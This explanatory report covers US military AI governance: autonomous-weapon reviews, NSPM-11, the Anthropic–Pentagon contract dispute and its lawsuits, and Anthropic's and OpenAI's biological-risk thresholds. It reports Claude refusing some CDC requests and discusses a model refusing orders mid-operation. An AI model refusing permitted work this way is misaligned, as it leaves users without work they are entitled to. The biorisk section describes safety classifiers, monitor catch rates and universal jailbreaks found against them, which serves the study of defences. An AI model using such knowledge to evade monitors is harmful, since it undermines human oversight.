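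The officials apply a flexible standard, because the directive sets no number of deaths or maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and notes that the lowest possible risk would mean never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon, but it lets officials from the organisation that wants the weapon decide how much risk to accept in each case. A working group that advises them includes lawyers and testing specialists, but all its members are government employees or serving military personnel.

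An approved weapon needs two new approvals if a change to its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it substantially outside what the officials examined. This is one of the directive's better features, since a software update can turn an approved weapon into a rather different one, but it depends on somebody recognising that the change is substantial.

### Exempt weapons, and the waiver

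Some things fall outside the directive altogether, including cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms. Four classes of weapon are inside it but do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. They may select only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment and not people.
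3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic jammers.

The testing requirements and the legal review still apply to these weapons. The branch that develops a weapon normally decides whether an exemption applies, and the working group advises if the branch asks. The branch can therefore classify its own product, as can a company that relies on the EU's exception for listed systems.

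Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a 10-by-10-kilometre area and dives on any tank of a certain model. The operator chooses the area and the model, but the drone chooses which tank to attack. Since a model of tank is not a specific target group, the drone is autonomous. It attacks instead of defending, so no exemption applies and it needs both approvals. If engineers later retrain it to attack fuel trucks as well, the target set has changed and it probably needs both approvals again. If the operator instead marked three tanks on a screen and the drone could attack only those three, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

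A gun on a crewed warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it, is also autonomous because it selects its own targets. It needs no senior review, however, because it is supervised, fires only at objects, and defends a crewed ship from an attack the crew could not counter manually. It would lose this exemption if the Navy allowed it to target people on a nearby beach or removed the sailor's ability to stop it.

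The defensive exemption is the most reasonable of the four, because a crew that has to aim by hand at twenty missiles will probably die. But exempt systems can still be dangerous. A new Patriot would plausibly qualify, since it is a supervised system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and Patriots caused the friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to announce it. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the department must still test the weapon and check its legality.

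### Software that recommends targets

Targeting decision support is software that helps people decide what to attack. It may match satellite images with intercepted messages, list and rank possible targets, or estimate how many civilians are nearby. It falls outside the senior review for two reasons. First, the directive applies only to weapons, and a program that only produces a list of targets is not a weapon. Second, even if a service builds the software into a weapon, the definition of semi-autonomous expressly allows it to cue and prioritise targets, provided the operator selects them.

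The legal distinction is clear but may not mean much in practice. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Many teams can work in parallel, so this rate doesn't prove that anyone approved a target carelessly. But if an officer has two minutes for a target and no independent information about it, the software has made most of the decision, even though the directive still treats it as the officer's.

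CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should update its definition to treat the software that links sensors, analysis and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This could cover too many systems, since military staff use software for maps, translation and intelligence summaries, and three senior officials cannot review every update. A narrower trigger could cover only software that nominates targets or estimates civilian casualties, and could take into account how much time and independent evidence the person reviewing its output will have. That would cover the systems most directly linked to deaths without requiring senior review of every mapping tool.

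An international rule requiring people to review AI-identified targets before an attack looks unlikely soon. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed that requirement from a draft framework on autonomous weapons, IANS reports. The draft still describes human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

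As of 2019, seven years after the directive appeared, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review. Later evidence has not settled whether any has. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The absence of known cases could mean that the rule deters developers, who keep a human decision in their designs to avoid two rounds of approval. It could also mean that the exemptions cover nearly everything the military has wanted so far, or that reviews happen in secret. Outsiders can't tell which, so the public record doesn't show whether the review has stopped a dangerous weapon or delayed a useful one.

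The evidence on the department's general guidelines for AI is better. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The 10 projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

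Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the survey doesn't show whether any needed senior review. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon passes its second review, and these answers suggest that teams do not routinely plan for monitoring. The Pentagon's responsible AI division, which could help them, had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026.

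### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current systems, but a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" is expected, and the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

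The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true of current operations, but the doctrine is meant to prepare for different ones, and neither it nor the directive requires what the official described.

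On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, calls for testing, and restricts suppliers' power to disable or alter AI that the military depends on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

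NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, a memorandum President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that sorted national-security uses of AI by their stakes. The framework prohibited some uses outright, such as removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It also prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI had undergone rigorous testing and trained people oversaw the result. It classed other uses as "high-impact", such as identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Before using a high-impact system, agencies had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and obtain an independent review.

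This framework covered some of the decision-support tools that Directive 3000.09 omits. A program for estimating civilian deaths, for example, is not a weapon and so needs no senior review under the directive, but the framework allowed its use only with testing and oversight. The framework was weakened by letting agencies apply it to themselves and grant waivers, but rescinding it removed the clearest stakes-based trigger for reviewing military AI other than weapons.

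The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". That is a weak argument against the nuclear and casualty rules, which concern reliability and human responsibility. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect the rights it mentions. The memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days that is as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules include a high-impact category, so some of the old requirements could return.

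NSPM-11 also required the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The department had not released an update by late September, according to IANS. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 version was still in force in early December, and nobody outside the government can say what a new one would change.

Annual revision has some merit, because the department took more than ten years to produce the last full rewrite. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the next revision should update the existing definitions but keep their basic structure. A House committee approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave most of the details to the department. A Senate committee's version is more specific, but its path through the full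 Congress was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The argument from the cost of delay

Reviews take time, and in a war people can die waiting for a weapon that would have protected them. For this reason, a memorandum on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and weigh it alongside the risk of using the system.

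Under the memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. A military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. If officials don't respond to a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Under a corrected version of 5 November, described in Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

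A hypothetical calculation shows why this argument is serious. Suppose a new interceptor would save one soldier's life a month but has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would eventually bring down a friendly aircraft with 100 people aboard. A six-month review that catches half of such flaws saves an expected 2.5 lives (0.05 × 0.5 × 100), but six soldiers die in the meantime. A ten-day review that catches only a fifth of them saves an expected one life and loses about a third of a life to the delay, so it is better than both the six-month review and no review. At these detection rates, the six-month review becomes the best choice only if the chance of a flaw is above roughly 19%.

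Counter-drone weapons suit the argument unusually well because the threat is already present, the target is a machine, and many of these systems would be exempt from senior review as supervised defences. The ten-day norm applies only to the legal review and starts once the lawyers have their information, so it does not reduce months of testing to ten days. According to the department's release, reposted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise compromises to safety.

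The case for speed is weaker for a weapon that searches a wide area for targets. A flaw could kill civilians, and the weapon may offer a military advantage without protecting the people waiting for it from an immediate threat. If the need is urgent, the existing waiver allows the Pentagon to skip the senior review. In a letter about the 90-day deadline for the new directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the danger to American troops from friendly fire. He also warned that an incident could lead the United States to lose access to foreign bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded systems into causing one. Losing that access could do more harm than several months of delay.

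Hegseth's memo also changes reviewers' incentives. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force responsible for getting counter-drone systems into use. The published summaries describe no similar duty for an official who approves one. A careful reviewer would record both the expected harm from waiting and the flaws that a shorter review might miss. If reviewers record only the harm from waiting, approving a request becomes safer for the official even when it puts troops in more danger.

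Pressure to approve weapons quickly will probably grow. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the command produces many weapons that select their own targets, the three officials will face far more requests than the public record suggests they have ever handled. More reviewers, more testing ranges and tests shared between programmes would shorten the wait without lowering the standard. If the review stays at its present size, using the waiver would be the easiest way to keep up.

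## Anthropic's limits on military use

Pentagon officials run the senior review of autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set limits from outside, through the terms on which the US military uses Claude. The Pentagon rejected two of those limits, and in 2026 it cancelled its contracts with the company. The dispute led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

### The two uses and the Pentagon's demand

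American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

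That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained his refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Agencies can already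 buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. Better models would strengthen this objection to surveillance, even as they weakened the one about the reliability of weapons.

Two days earlier, Hegseth had told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

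At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth posted that his department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

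OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a deal the same day. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The phrase "safety layer" suggests a technical filter, which could be combined with a contract that permits any lawful use, but a rival's angry description is poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers is also weak evidence, because he made it while negotiating.

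### The designation and the lawsuits

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. He justified the decision with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

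On 9 March, Anthropic filed two suits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in a preliminary decision on 26 March and a final one on 27 August. The law before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She considered the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these wider penalties.

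The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority held that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to Claude afterwards. It also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, regardless of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

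The judges drew different conclusions from similar facts. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. majority counted refusals at one agency as evidence that Claude might fail to cooperate when lives were at stake. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also thought Anthropic could in theory push updates. But the evidence before Lin was that Anthropic would have to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon would test before using.

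The worry about training is more convincing than the one about sabotage. A model could refuse an unusual order mid-operation without anyone at Anthropic intending it, and deleting a clause from the contract wouldn't prevent that. But the same is true of every large language model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this worry doesn't explain why the government excluded only Anthropic.

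On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation she struck down and the wider measures that went with it.

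### A trigger in a supplier's contract

Anthropic's two limits are a use trigger because they prohibit certain uses however well Claude does in tests. Anthropic judges the stakes once, when it writes the terms, and the customer then decides day to day whether its own work complies. Anthropic has less control than Hegseth's term "veto power" suggests, because it cannot see how the military uses Claude. It would learn of a breach only if someone told it, and could then do little more than complain, sue or end the contract.

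Michael describes something closer to a veto. He says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever sought a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence of restrictions on those decisions beyond the usage policies. If Michael is right, the exception was badly designed. There is no time to call a supplier during a missile attack, and requiring permission by phone replaces a rule agreed in advance with a separate decision on each operation. A written exemption for missile defence would have avoided both problems.

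### NSPM-11's answer

Two clauses in NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on national-security AI, bear directly on such limits. The first requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

It is unclear whether government approval would excuse all of those acts or only modification. The White House fact sheet on the directive, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies prior approval to disabling and degrading as well. Under that reading, the Pentagon could approve a supplier's off switch in advance.

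The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the clause as a ban on "kill switches". On that reading, the version of Claude that Lin described already complies, because Anthropic cannot access it. An official who read the clause more strictly could argue that a contractual right to forbid a use also counts as a capability to "prevent use". Hegseth's January order makes the question less urgent because it rules out such contract terms either way.

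Under the second clause, agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't define "pattern". Refusing one contract probably isn't enough, but a company that insisted on the same limits in every negotiation would risk losing its contracts.

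NSPM-11 also requires systems to be reliable, which is the standard behind Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons. The dispute over the limit on autonomous weapons is about who decides whether a system is reliable enough.

### Should the supplier have a say?

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. It trained Claude and has watched it make mistakes in many settings, while a military buyer sees mainly its own tests. In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits were based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance, because whether the government should be able to compile a file on every citizen is a political question, and an AI company has no special expertise in it. Anthropic did raise a technical problem with surveillance, warning that Claude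 might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic could share what it knows about failures without having a right to refuse, by giving the Pentagon its test results and letting the Pentagon decide. That would be enough if someone independent then reviewed the decision, but the Pentagon's senior review has no outside members, and NSM-25's independent reviews of high-impact uses no longer exist. A supplier's refusal is a crude substitute for an outside reviewer, but it is currently one of the few checks from outside the government.

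The case against these limits rests on democratic authority over the armed forces. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's chief executive. If several suppliers wrote their own rules, the military's options would depend on which company's model it was using. A future supplier might also refuse a use that most people would support, such as helping to arm an ally under attack.

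However, companies often decline government work, and a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can normally go elsewhere. The democratic argument is also weaker than it looks because "lawful" here means whatever the government's own lawyers interpret existing law to permit, and Congress has not set detailed rules for either of the disputed uses.

The argument that the military depends on Anthropic is harder to answer. By February the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and the government allowed up to six months to replace it. During those months the military was at war and could not easily switch to another supplier, which gave Anthropic real power even if it never used it. Anthropic offered to keep Claude available during any transition, which reduces the danger, but a commander would still be relying on the company's goodwill. Having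 several suppliers would protect the military better, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to speed up their purchases from more than one.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions hinder it. A company that discovers a dangerous fault may then hesitate to propose a limit in writing for fear of punishment.

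### A red-line framework for government contracts

A draft framework for government AI contracts, written with Google in mind, tries to make a supplier's limits more precise and less dependent on one executive. It has two standards:

1. *Human control over force.* A person must make an independent judgement about each attack. The standard also covers software that recommends targets, and a system fails if it produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate them. Defences against incoming weapons are exempt.
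2. *No untargeted profiling.* Agencies may not use the company's AI to turn bulk data, including data they bought, into profiles of people who are not already under individual investigation. Analysis of anyone in the United States needs a judge's approval for that person.

A seven-member internal body reviews any contract that might involve either standard before the company signs it. Four members come from AI research, two from the public-sector business and one from another field, such as the law of war. The body has ten business days to complete its review and can extend that by ten more. It cannot block a contract. If it finds a breach, the chief scientist or chief executive can still go ahead after giving written reasons, but the company's AI staff receive an annual report on how often that happened.

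The framework also has a cloud-only condition for contracts that involve either standard. Models must run on the company's servers, or on the customer's servers with a permanent connection to the company, so that the company can monitor use and suspend service within 72 hours. Offline networks may run only narrow models for jobs such as translation, after engineers have removed the models' ability to select targets or profile people.

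A hypothetical contract covers a model that compares drone video with intercepted phone calls and lists buildings to bomb in a foreign war. The model produces 600 recommendations a day. Five officers, each working ten hours a day, approve or reject them, which leaves five minutes for each building. The model runs on a classified network with no outside connection, and the contract permits any lawful use.

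The first standard applies because the model helps to select occupied buildings as targets. The framework sets no minimum time, so the body would consider the officers' workload and what evidence they can see. Five minutes might be enough for a missile launcher plainly visible on video, but it is hardly enough for a block of flats that the model picked from phone calls. In that case, the body would probably ask for fewer recommendations or more officers.

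The second standard allows the model to identify unknown people in a war zone, provided that any attack on them meets the first standard. But "any lawful use" would also let the Pentagon use the model to analyze purchased data about Americans, so the contract would need a clause prohibiting that. The offline network fails the cloud-only condition. The company's leaders could still sign the contract, and its AI staff would later see the override counted in the annual report.

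If the Pentagon agreed to a connected network instead, the contract would conflict with NSPM-11, because the power to suspend service within 72 hours could disable a system that troops depend on. The Pentagon could approve that power in advance if the fact sheet's reading is correct, but an official seems unlikely to do so for a targeting system in wartime. Lin could dismiss the fear of sabotage partly because Anthropic had no access to its deployed models, but a company that followed this framework would have that access.

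The framework therefore could not remain intact under NSPM-11. The internal review could stay, since the memorandum doesn't stop a company from examining a contract and declining to sign it. The two standards might also stay as contract terms if the memorandum were read narrowly and Hegseth dropped his demand for any lawful use. The off switch would probably have to be removed. A neutral auditor with a security clearance could check the logs instead, and the company could refuse to renew the contract after a serious breach, but a misused system would keep running until the contract ended.

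## Biological-risk safeguards for Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's limits on military use apply to customers that sign a contract and say roughly what they want. Someone trying to make a biological weapon could seek help through an ordinary account, so Anthropic and OpenAI rely on capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Both companies first applied these safeguards in 2025, Anthropic to Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI to ChatGPT agent in July, although neither had shown that its model had crossed the threshold.

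### Who might misuse a model, and what stands in the way

The threat models sort attackers by what they already know, because that determines what a model could add.

| Attacker | What a model could add | Remaining barrier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, such as someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience | Help at every stage of making and using a known weapon | Practical skill, the judgement to notice the model's mistakes, and persistence | Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, later CB-1; OpenAI's "High" |
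| Trained individual | Faster research and troubleshooting | Access to materials, and errors that could cost months | None of its own, but OpenAI also guards against this case |
| Well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have, for a new kind of weapon | The shortage of those specialists, unless a model can replace them | Anthropic's CB-2 |

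An attacker has to plan the work, obtain materials, produce the weapon and use it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), such projects demand a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have at least one bottleneck. A model that explains textbook biology makes little difference, but help from a model that gets a novice past a bottleneck could determine whether the attempt succeeds.

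OpenAI published its analysis in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards released with the model. OpenAI calls a step "critical" if failing at it would seriously delay or deter an attacker, many types of attacker face it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. The company expects an attacker to need the model's help over weeks or months, which would give OpenAI time to notice.

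The main disagreement is about how much of the barrier is knowledge. A chatbot can supply knowledge but is much less able to supply the skill people acquire in a laboratory. In its system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reports that most experts it surveyed consider this skill important, while some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated.

Biological weapons meet every criterion for a high-stakes domain except, arguably, speed. A pandemic can kill people who never had any contact with the attacker or the model. An outbreak takes weeks to spread, but that delay helps little because a new vaccine takes months at best. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater. Nobody knows how likely it is that someone will attempt a biological attack and succeed.

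### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

At that time, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were increasingly strict sets of safeguards. All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2. The next threshold covered a model able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that assistance against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

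The most direct test was an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the internet-only group, 42% to the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to the group with Opus 4. Anthropic also had the models work through two long virology tasks by themselves.

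| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, score relative to internet group | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules out ASL-3 capability; above 80% indicates it | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |

Opus 4 was under the acceptable limit in the uplift trial, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3 capability. That was sensible given such small groups. Anthropic gives both averages a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), which puts the limit within the possible range.

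The trial's upper threshold, five times the internet group's score, was also badly chosen. With that group scoring 25%, even a perfect plan would score only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore help to clear a model, but it could not have shown by those thresholds that one was dangerous.

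The other evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial made critical mistakes. A set of virology questions was no longer useful because an older Claude model had beaten the expert average of 22.1%.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone that called for more evaluation. Specialists had found it clearly weaker than Opus 4, and its uplift was lower. "Cannot rule out" was therefore a judgement on the evidence as a whole, and another reviewer might have judged Sonnet 4 differently.

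Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place because it had started preparing them before it knew whether it would need them. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also monitors conversations after they happen, pays researchers who find ways around the classifiers, and aims to fix such weaknesses within days to weeks.

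The safeguards mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. They are not meant to stop someone from getting a single well-known fact. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get exemptions from some of the blocking for legitimate research.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to keep criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights and circulating the model without its safeguards. The controls included requiring two people to approve access and limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. In the same month, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a malicious employee with the right access.

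### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and complete multi-step tasks. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level for a model that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the level because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. A company that compared each model only with the previous one might never notice that a series of small improvements had crossed the threshold.

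The improvement in test results was small. On 350 virology questions, the model did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier OpenAI models but scored below the median expert's 42%. The gain was clearest on questions whose answers were in obscure publications. On ten such questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

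Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The clearest evidence of uplift was for trained people, while the threshold refers to novices. OpenAI's threat model also covers experts working with known threats, and the company put safeguards against this in place before launch.

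OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes on harmful biological information. Those with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% on one quiz, against 44.7% for those without it. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI concluded that the product gave no large advantage, and later cited the result as evidence that novices gained no "significant uplift". The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so a moderate one remains possible. It also tested the product with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic removed them. OpenAI's result therefore helps in judging whether the safeguards work, but is of little help in judging what the model could do without them.

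OpenAI's safeguards resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and two automated monitors check all its traffic. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second flags dangerous responses. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepts false alarms so that the monitor misses fewer dangerous responses. It also bans suspicious accounts, may report extreme cases to the police, and planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

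Outside testing showed why several layers are necessary. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed all seven. The research organisation FAR.AI considered the product more resistant than comparable models but warned that its heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the "High" classification and found the safeguards sufficient, so the launch went ahead. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The following month OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, again without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its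 own "High" security controls against theft in place, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim because the standard is so vague.

### How "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof

Anthropic explained that its 2025 policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This reversed the ordinary approach, in which safeguards begin once someone has shown that a model is dangerous. Anthropic described its decision to apply the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, but the second condition arguably required it, because the company's tests had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold.

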